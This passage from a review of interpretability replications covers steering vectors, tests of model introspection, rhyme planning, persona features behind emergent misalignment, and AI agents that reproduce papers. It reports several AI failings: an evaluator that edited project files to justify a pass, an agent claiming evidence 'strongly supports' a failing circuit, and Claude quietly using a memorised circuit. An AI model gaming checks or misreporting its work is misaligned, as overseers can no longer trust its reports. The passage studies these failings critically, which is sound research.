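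This could have happened even if no directions are inert. The random vector had a length of one, so if v has a length of 10, their sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.995 to v and should give nearly the same result. The tables also don't compare steered with unsteered text, so steering may have barely changed the classifier scores, in which case any two vectors would look equivalent.

That second explanation seems likely for the most striking result. The researchers built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet d was only 0.19. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so the researchers could equally well have used its reverse. If the second vector really controlled sentiment, reversing it should reverse its effect,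 and a match with v would depend on luck. If neither vector had much effect, they would match whichever sign was used.

One set of results counts against equivalence. On the prompts most like those used to build the vectors, the versions with and without the random vector differed by about 0.7 standard deviations (d) for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise in the scores should increase the standard deviation and so make d smaller.

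The logits are a more direct test, because here the random vector was as long as v. Adding it to v moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as v alone had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. Some of this movement may be a shift shared by all tokens, which would not change the probabilities, but an inert direction would hardly move the logits at all.

The paper instead compares this movement with the distance between the results of v and of a separate random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen, which the researchers take as support for equivalence, but a model with no inert directions could give the same ratio. If v and the random vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular, v is at a distance of 1 from v plus a random vector and √2 from a separate random vector. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2,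 or about 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so its logits do respond more to some directions than to others, but the difference is much smaller than it would have to be for the argument to hold.

The experiments therefore don't establish that steering vectors are interchangeable in the strict sense. Braun and colleagues provide better support for a weaker version of the claim. They used seven kinds of training prompt to produce vectors for the same behaviour, and the vectors had similar effects on average even though some cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can't both be close to the model's own direction for a behaviour, so successful steering isn't enough to identify that direction.

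Researchers who can steer a model can also read its activations, which provide evidence that the outputs alone do not. Panickssery and colleagues compared their refusal vector with the activations on each token of an ordinary reply. The vector matched the activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" and pointed away from those on the description of the forbidden act. Separation in the training data may also be informative. In artificial data built with a single known direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.91 between their signal-to-noise ratio and how closely the steering vector matched that direction. It is uncertain whether a behaviour such as sycophancy has a single true direction in a real model.

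## Introspection, planning and persona results repeated on open models

Several prominent findings about steering and dictionaries come from models whose weights are not public. Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect a steering vector in their own activations, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. OpenAI linked broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o to a few SAE features. Other researchers have since tested whether each of these three findings transfers to open models.

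### Asking Claude about injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for a word such as "dust" from just before the question through the answer. Lindsey built the vector by recording the activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words.

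An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and affirmed the injection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a steered model could pass by inferring the injection from an odd word in its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and no production model falsely claimed an injection in 100 control trials. The same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Lindsey called this a limited, functional form of introspective awareness and stressed that the models usually failed.

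The original data already suggested that detection might not depend on the concept. Random vectors triggered detection in 9 of 100 trials, though only at much higher strength. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as ordinary ones.

### A document that helps one model and hurts another

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a version of the test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange, before they asked the question, so its answer had to depend on what the attention layers had stored about earlier tokens. Their test was easier than Lindsey's in one respect, because the model didn't have to name the concept. They fixed the opening "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes".

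When the team asked only whether a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After they added a document arguing that language models can introspect, which included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. Accuracy, the average of the probabilities of "yes" with an injection and "no" without one, rose from 50.1% to 69.6%. The team repeated the test on two larger models.

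| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Llama, the document raised the probability of "yes" to 97% even without an injection. Given that rate, an accuracy of 37.9% implies a probability of about 73% with an injection, so injecting a concept made Llama less likely to report one.

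The wording of the question mattered as much as the document. When the team falsely told the 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned its weights, accuracy with the document was 84%, higher than with the true description. Accuracy was also 84% when they filled the document with meaningless Latin and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. The model evidently could not identify the kind of intervention, and an active concept may be enough to answer the vague question without any introspection.

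Injections barely moved the answers to plain factual control questions but moved the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the answers to confusing questions moved more than the answers to the question about injections, so greater uncertainty could explain part of the effect.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

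Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, followed Lindsey's procedure more closely but used 821 concepts instead of 50. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed an injection, worst to best layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept, worst to best layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
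| False claims without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages exclude incoherent answers. For Llama, the researchers also kept only the steering strengths at which the best layer reached 25% detection, which makes its results look somewhat better. Because there were so few control trials, the actual false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Lindsey had noticed that a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals often named apples when nobody had injected anything. If the models had access to the content of the injection, their wrong answers should at least resemble the injected concept.

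Other experiments also distinguished detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less, especially when the injection was in later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came as late as the 43rd word on average. This is probably because the model detects something unusual, and continued steering then pushes the right word into its text.

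Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some information about the concept remains after steering stops. Their Qwen model could often pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine, but accuracy varied by concept. With the document, it chose "programming" in almost every trial where that was correct, but also in many where it wasn't, and it almost never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel's team accepts this limitation.

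### Controls for a bias towards "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald confirmed that injections rarely make a model say "yes" to simple factual questions. False "yes" answers were more common when the questions imitated the injection prompt. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections more often than it gave either of these false answers, so a bias toward "yes" probably accounts for only part of the effect at that setting.

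In another control, the steered model read a conversation between a researcher and a different model, and judged whether that model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way, but at many layers it answered yes about as often as when it was asked about itself. At some early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model than about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states.

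They later found a simpler explanation, which was that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, detection at those layers fell to about the same level. With a short prompt about another model, false claims became far more common, though often still less common than claims about the model itself. The two researchers kept the comparison in the revised paper but explained why they had lost confidence in their first interpretation.

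Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the basic result, but they also labelled many of these prompt-only trials as injections. When the models were given a third answer, for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Both models may therefore be reacting to anything unusual. Lindsey had found that Claude models could copy a sentence and separately name a concept injected over it, but that test doesn't require the model to decide which kind of intervention took place. Outsiders cannot run the three-way test on Claude's activations.

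Singh and colleagues could not reproduce even the basic result on Qwen 2.5 72B. The prompt may explain this, since Pearson-Vogel's team found that the same model performed weakly at detection without a document in the prompt but reached 79% to 94% accuracy with any of their documents.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Lindsey, suggests that training also affects the result. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After chat training, it made no false claims but detected few injections. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims from 0% to 7.3%, so chat models may have learned to deny having internal states.

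Together, the outside studies reproduced the behaviour in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They give much stronger support to the claim that some models can detect a disturbance than to the claim that models can report what is in their activations.

### A planned rhyme at the line break

The poetry finding comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025). The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

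The team then suppressed those features, injected a feature for "green", and repeated this at each position in the prompt. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a new word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested the position result on seven combinations of open transcoders and four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Anthropic had found its features by tracing a particular completion back through the model. Jacopin had no tools to do this with the open transcoders, so he searched instead for features whose directions favour a rhyming word. This search finds features that make the model say a word, and it could miss features that represent a plan in another form.

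In all seven combinations, the injection had an effect at only one position, as in Anthropic's figure. But that position was never a line break. In six combinations it was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. An effect just before the rhyme is weak evidence of planning, because the model computes its next-word prediction there. Injecting random features also had the largest effect at the last token, raising the probability of the words those features promote, though this effect was much weaker.

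Jacopin also checked every feature active at the line breaks, using one prompt per combination. Features that favoured the upcoming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. Jacopin therefore reproduced the shape of Anthropic's figure but not the planned-word features behind it.

Missing details made the comparison harder. Anthropic gave no steering strengths, so Jacopin tried eight, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25. Anthropic also gave no baseline probabilities, which can make it hard to tell a large effect from a negligible one. In one Qwen model, the injection multiplied the word's probability by 33,860 but raised it to only 0.009. In the best Gemma and Llama combinations, the probability reached 0.48 and 0.85, high enough to change the text.

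### When the injected word counts as its own success

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan, so Jacopin also cut the prompt at the line break and had three of the four models write the whole last line. For Gemma 2 2B, the natural rhyme was with "about", and the injected word was "around". A line counted as a success if its last word was in the rhyme group of "around", which includes "found".

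The injection affected only the next word. With steering, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", but the typical line still ended in the original rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about." Lines that began with "around" and repeated it at the end also counted as successes, so the apparent effect depended on how Jacopin treated them.

| Lines counted as successes, out of 720 | Without steering | With steering |
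|---|---|---|
| Last word is in the injected rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
| Last word is in the group but is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Last word is in the group and "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Steering seems to have redirected some rhymes by the first count (p = 0.03), but by the second the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The third count covers too few lines to support Jacopin's reading that steering removed rhymes the model would have produced on its own. Only 17 steered lines lacked the word "around", and at the unsteered rate fewer than one would have qualified. Jacopin chose these recounts after seeing the data, but even the most generous count is about 5%, far below Anthropic's 70%.

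Jacopin recommends a similar recount whenever the injected word alone can satisfy the success measure. This applies to Anthropic's 70% figure, which counts lines ending in the injected word. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the word also appeared elsewhere in those lines.

The last experiment used no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical until the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each, and replaced one poem's activations at the line break with the other's at every layer. This produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference within chance. This is good evidence that the line break doesn't control the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. However, the model could still get the rhyme from the third line's final word, which the replacement left in place.

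### Planning in larger models

Other studies suggest that the last word of the previous line is important. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could change the rhyme in all their models by steering at that word. Steering at the line break worked in only some of them, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They found signs of planning even in their smallest models, though these signs were weaker. Jacopin's feature injections failed at the previous line's last word too, but those injections used directions for particular words, whereas Maar's team used contrastive vectors.

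In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhymes that Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters produced. They turned down the rhyme-sound features active at the end of the first line and turned up those for another sound. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger, probes become able to read the rhyme from activations at the line break. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so the steering results are stronger evidence of planning.

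The evidence for planning in larger open models is therefore fairly good, but less independent than the number of papers suggests. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the study of Qwen rhymes, and Callum McDougall, who worked on the study of many models, both co-wrote Anthropic's original study.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for its cause in GPT-4o.

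OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Amplifying one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, they examined features whose activation had fallen and tested whether restoring them would realign the model.

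Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found features similar to OpenAI's in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They began the project before learning of OpenAI's work, so the agreement is partly independent. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and searched for features whose directions matched the average change in activations. These included features for villains, cruelty, sarcasm and psychological manipulation. Switching off ten selected features in a single layer of each model substantially reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them.

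The same features also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though less so, which complicates the explanation. Arditi and Chen suggested, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and any further fine-tuning partly releases them. SAEs trained on pretraining text also found far fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chat data, even though OpenAI had used pretraining text successfully.

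Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the test to Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and also used the same Llama and Qwen models. They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, which removes changes common to both. From the 200 features that had increased most and the 200 that had decreased most, they used the feature labels to choose about 30 per model.

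About 20% of the chosen features induced misalignment when amplified. The strongest, a jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the three models with a random baseline, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, while random features from the same list of 200 averaged 0.2% or less.

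This baseline shows that the labels help find features that cause misalignment. It doesn't show that fine-tuning works through those features, because amplifying a feature for evil jailbreak personas would probably make a model act badly regardless of the fine-tuning. A better control would use features with similar labels that fine-tuning left unchanged. The size of a feature's increase also didn't predict how well it steered.

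Suppressing misalignment is more relevant to its cause than inducing it. Steering against one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three fields tested. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it, whereas OpenAI's ten features did both. The open-model results support OpenAI's broader claim that persona features can control misalignment, but not the idea that one feature explains it in every model.

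### Whether different models learn similar features

Transfer tests like these assume that different models learn similar features. Vetter and colleagues report that three of their four effective Llama features, and one Qwen feature, were among those Arditi and Chen had found. Both teams used the same Llama and Qwen dictionaries, which weakens this evidence. The Gemma results are more informative because they come from different models and dictionaries. But the researchers deliberately looked for Gemma labels about jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm, so they were likely to find the same categories.

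Researchers can test whether features in two models respond to the same things by running both models on the same text and correlating the features' activations, as Bricken and colleagues did for two one-layer models. Similar labels don't establish this, and neither does cosine similarity when the models are unrelated, because their activation spaces have different coordinates. None of the persona studies reports such correlations.

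In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a persona direction between two Qwen 2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction therefore still had an effect in the second model, though a small one. The test doesn't cover models with different pretraining.

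### Reading a failure on a small model

If a finding about Claude fails to appear in a small open model, researchers should first check whether the small model can do the task, because a null result means little if it can't. Jacopin could not run the replacement test on Llama 3.2 1B because the model rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the required prompts.

A replication can also fail because of the dictionary or the choice of features. In Jacopin's tests, the size of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model. Within the same Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold. The smaller Qwen model also showed stronger effects than the larger one in both matched comparisons, so model size alone doesn't explain the results.

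A well-run test that fails on a small model limits only the general claim that language models plan rhymes at the line break. To find out whether size is the reason, someone could repeat Jacopin's replacement test on Gemma 2 9B, where steering at the line break works. If replacing the activations changed the rhyme in the 9B model, the null result in Gemma 2 2B would probably reflect a real difference between the models. If it didn't, the test itself might be unable to detect this kind of planning.

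## How replication is done and reported in interpretability

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability results other researchers have tried to replicate, or how often they succeeded. The field has no register of replications, and no conference seems to run a reproducibility track for interpretability. Anyone who wants a success rate would have to work it out from forum posts, preprints and conference papers, which cover only what researchers chose to test and publish.

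### Who repeats the work

The replicators range from single researchers to rival companies. Neel Nanda rebuilt Anthropic's one-layer dictionary, and EleutherAI, a non-profit, compared dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Researchers at University College London wrote two of the studies of training text. Google DeepMind followed up Anthropic's work on using features to detect harmful prompts. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme worked on the comparison with neurons, but they are less independent than the others because Anthropic runs the programme and published much of the work being tested.

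Several of these studies first appeared as online posts. Posts are quick to publish, and readers can respond in public, as one did with an explanation for Nanda's idle features. But posts can appear without review. EleutherAI's blog post and later paper, for example, gave different figures for the overlap between two seeds.

The nearest official venue for interpretability replications is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which covers all of machine learning and is open to them on the same terms as any others. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Joelle Pineau launched the challenge in 2018 as a small community experiment, and in 2026 it became an official track at a major conference for the first time. Under the entry rules that NeurIPS (2026) announced in May, the journal TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the challenge.

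### Shared models, dictionaries and tools

Most outside teams could not afford to train every model and dictionary they test. They rely on a few free resources:

- Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 SAEs, and Llama Scope comes from researchers at Fudan University.
- Neuronpedia lets people inspect these dictionaries and steer with them without writing code.
- SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs and loading published ones.
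- EleutherAI released the Pythia models, with copies saved throughout training and extra seeds for the smaller sizes, as well as software for training SAEs and labelling their features.

The drawback of shared tools is that many teams test the same sparse autoencoders. The study of feature absorption, AxBench, two replies to AxBench, the probing study on 113 datasets and the audit of benchmark noise all used Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind trained the whole collection from one seed, so a feature that appears only with that seed would look equally reliable to all six teams. Studies can also inherit a tool's defaults. Ronge and colleagues probably used plain addition for steering because it is Neuronpedia's default.

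The choice of language models is narrow too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the models available for study are not a representative sample of possible models, because their makers built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Replicating a finding in ten open models is therefore weaker evidence that it generalizes than replicating it in ten randomly sampled models would be, especially when several of the open models belong to the same family.

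### What it means for a finding to carry over

Trott also proposes five senses in which two models could have the same mechanism. Components in different models might perform the same function, be at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry in weight or activation space.

To try out two of these, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every model, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The growth curves of different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, though any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. Trott identified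 the heads by what they attended to and did not test their effect on the output.

Studies that compared dictionaries trained from different random seeds mostly tested whether the features' directions matched. Trott considers performing the same function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, so a replication that compares only directions can miss a match in function, which matters most.

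### Reporting how much a result varies

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much the results of circuit discovery change when researchers repeat the analysis on slightly different data. Circuit discovery scores each connection in a model by how much it affects the output, averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps the most important connections. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement (the bootstrap) and ran the whole analysis on each.

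Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between circuits under resampling was 0.56. The index is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits that have 20 connections each and share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

Changing the method could make a bigger difference. In one task, a model must continue "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. In a chat version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, two variants of the method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither is clearly better by that measure. The instability on the other two tasks is less surprising, because the circuits there disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more.

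Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers do the following:

- Report the average overlap between circuits, and the variation in their error, over at least 100 resampled datasets.
- Justify the settings and show how the result changes with them.
- Vary the strength of the intervention instead of reporting one value.

They tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which their own average falls well short of.

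Resampling the training examples would not catch every problem with steering. The vectors that Braun and colleagues tested hardly changed with new examples, yet they often had the opposite of the intended effect. A steering paper therefore also needs to report how much the effects vary across questions.

### Running the code behind a paper

Papers often leave out details that a replicator needs. Anthropic did not report the steering strengths for its rhyme experiment, and Wu and colleagues did not release the instructions they sampled for AxBench. Other problems are in the computation itself, such as the scoring rule that inflated DoLa's results.

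In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that runs a project's code, repeats its experiments without seeing the final report, and tests the findings on new examples or another model. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents. Of those 20, ten tested hypotheses from published work, such as how GPT-2 completes acronyms, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were code repositories from human researchers' papers.

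Over 90% of the projects failed at least one check for reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one for coherence. These percentages combine agent and human work, so they are not failure rates for human papers. A failed check also doesn't necessarily mean that a project's results were wrong. A project fails one of the reproducibility checks if it repeats a block of code unnecessarily, and human experts agreed with the evaluator's verdicts on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. The scoring was also strict, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs.

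| | Agents testing published hypotheses | Agents on open questions | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects without adequate statistics | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Time a human expert needed | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The clearest difference between the groups is missing statistics, such as error bars or significance tests for the main results. The 24 projects with this fault are the same 24 of 30 (80%) that failed on coherence. Seven of the 30 did not justify important choices, and seven did not fully carry out their plan. The paper's averages imply that only one project drew a conclusion that contradicted its own recorded results. In that project, an agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's.

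Code errors were also common, including models that would not load, missing packages and arrays of the wrong shape. Agents often fixed these a few steps later, so some may not have affected the final results. A less visible fault in the acronym project was that the agent used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. As a result, it reported a correlation of 0.66, while the evaluator got 0.72. Among the human repositories, one lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper, and another contained a corrupted notebook.

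The evaluator found 67 of the 87 faults that human experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project, so this is a fairly weak test of the evaluator. The benefit of running code is clearer. The full evaluator agreed with the experts over 80% of the time, while versions that could not run code averaged about 45%. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Most of the projects concern circuits or attention heads, so they provide little direct evidence about dictionaries and steering.

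### AI agents as replicators

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce results from across machine learning, using one published result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and on 27% of those without weights. When there was no code, the best rate was 15%.

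These failures probably have more to do with the agents than with the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which humans reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. Those were different papers, but the humans' success rate was much higher than the agents'. None of the four agents ran on one of the strongest models of 2026, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget, so most of them stopped early.

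Such attempts are hard to interpret in bulk. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* was a much larger effort, which used coding agents to try to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML conference. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Both criteria are easy to meet with about 16 claims per paper. Only 266 papers, or 12%, reproduced fully. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. The totals cover the whole conference, so they do not show how interpretability papers did.

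Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, ran a test specific to interpretability. They gave three AI systems the main claim of each of 16 recent papers and barred them from seeing the papers or their code. Each system had to design and run its own experiments. Human experts then scored how sound each attempt was in four areas. The team's own system, Mechanist, scored highest:

| Area | Mechanist's score | What the experts looked for |
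|---|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% | Enough data, with training and test sets kept apart |
| Design | 83.3% | Suitable methods, controls and tuning |
| Execution | 92.2% | The specified models and data, with no silent substitutions |
| Analysis | 86.5% | Sound statistics and conclusions that follow from the results |

The percentages are scores for the replication attempts, and an attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. High scores are therefore evidence that an AI system can run a respectable test of an interpretability claim. They don't measure how often the 16 claims were right, and the paper doesn't report what share of them replicated.

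In the comparison between systems, one steering experiment required a method called recursive feature machines, but Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, used contrastive activation addition. It also used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. A null result from the wrong method at an untuned strength would be very weak evidence against the original claim.

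Successful replications by AI have a different weakness, which is that the model may have learned the answer in training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But when the researchers asked Claude about one well-known circuit, it listed the components from memory, including their layer and head numbers. It could also guess roughly how another circuit worked. Claude never mentioned recognising the memorised circuit while analysing it.

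To test whether the agent used its experimental results, the team mixed scrambled values into them. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the values were scrambled. The agent evidently relied on the data to some extent, but it may have filled the gaps from memory. Agreement with a published result can also be the wrong goal. One paper had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

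Mechanist's test used recent papers, which makes memorisation less likely. However, the system can consult a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, and the test description does not mention removing the 16 target papers from it.

People who work with AI assistants need similar checks. One researcher's account from 2026 describes a steering experiment, done with some help from Claude, that seemed to succeed on all 60 prompts, but the model was repeating one word and the scoring counted this as success. With repetitive text excluded, the success rate peaked at 86.7%. In another experiment, copying activations from one prompt to another seemed to transfer a skill 54% of the time, but only because the copied part contained the answer. Correcting this reduced the rate to zero. The researcher then tried an edit known to work, which also failed in the same set-up, so the zero was uninformative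 too. This is one person's account, but replicators should copy the last check, because a failure to replicate means little until the same procedure has detected an effect that is known to exist.

### Which results get published

Published reports of both successes and failures favour striking cases. Anthropic showcased features that worked, and Ronge and colleagues highlighted ones that failed, so neither set of examples shows how often features work. Studies that tested every item in a set fixed in advance, such as the 500 concepts per layer in AxBench or the 40 datasets of Tan and colleagues, are much better evidence on that question.

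Unpublished results could make a finding look more or less reliable than it is. Suppose a finding holds in 80% of models and ten teams each test it in a different one. On average, eight will confirm it and two will not. If the eight decide that a confirmation is too dull to write up, the literature will contain only the two failures, even though the finding holds in most models. If journals and readers prefer positive results, the two failures will go unpublished instead. Nobody knows which happens more often in interpretability.

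The incentive to overstate is easier to see because it shows in the abstracts. Arad and colleagues claimed a threefold improvement in steering, and on the critical side, Korznikov and colleagues claimed that random baselines match trained SAEs. Both claims went further than the full results support.

Some researchers have also publicly corrected themselves, including Lederman and Mahowald on an introspection experiment and Kantamneni and Engels on SAE probes.

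*Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences should set up a track for refutations and critiques. It warns that when flawed papers win recognition, they encourage less rigorous, more heavily promoted work and waste the time of researchers who build on them. The track would give critics a place to publish, but it could also reward exaggerated refutations, and it would not help teams that successfully replicate a result. A reproducibility track suits those teams better, provided reviewers accept a confirmation as a contribution.
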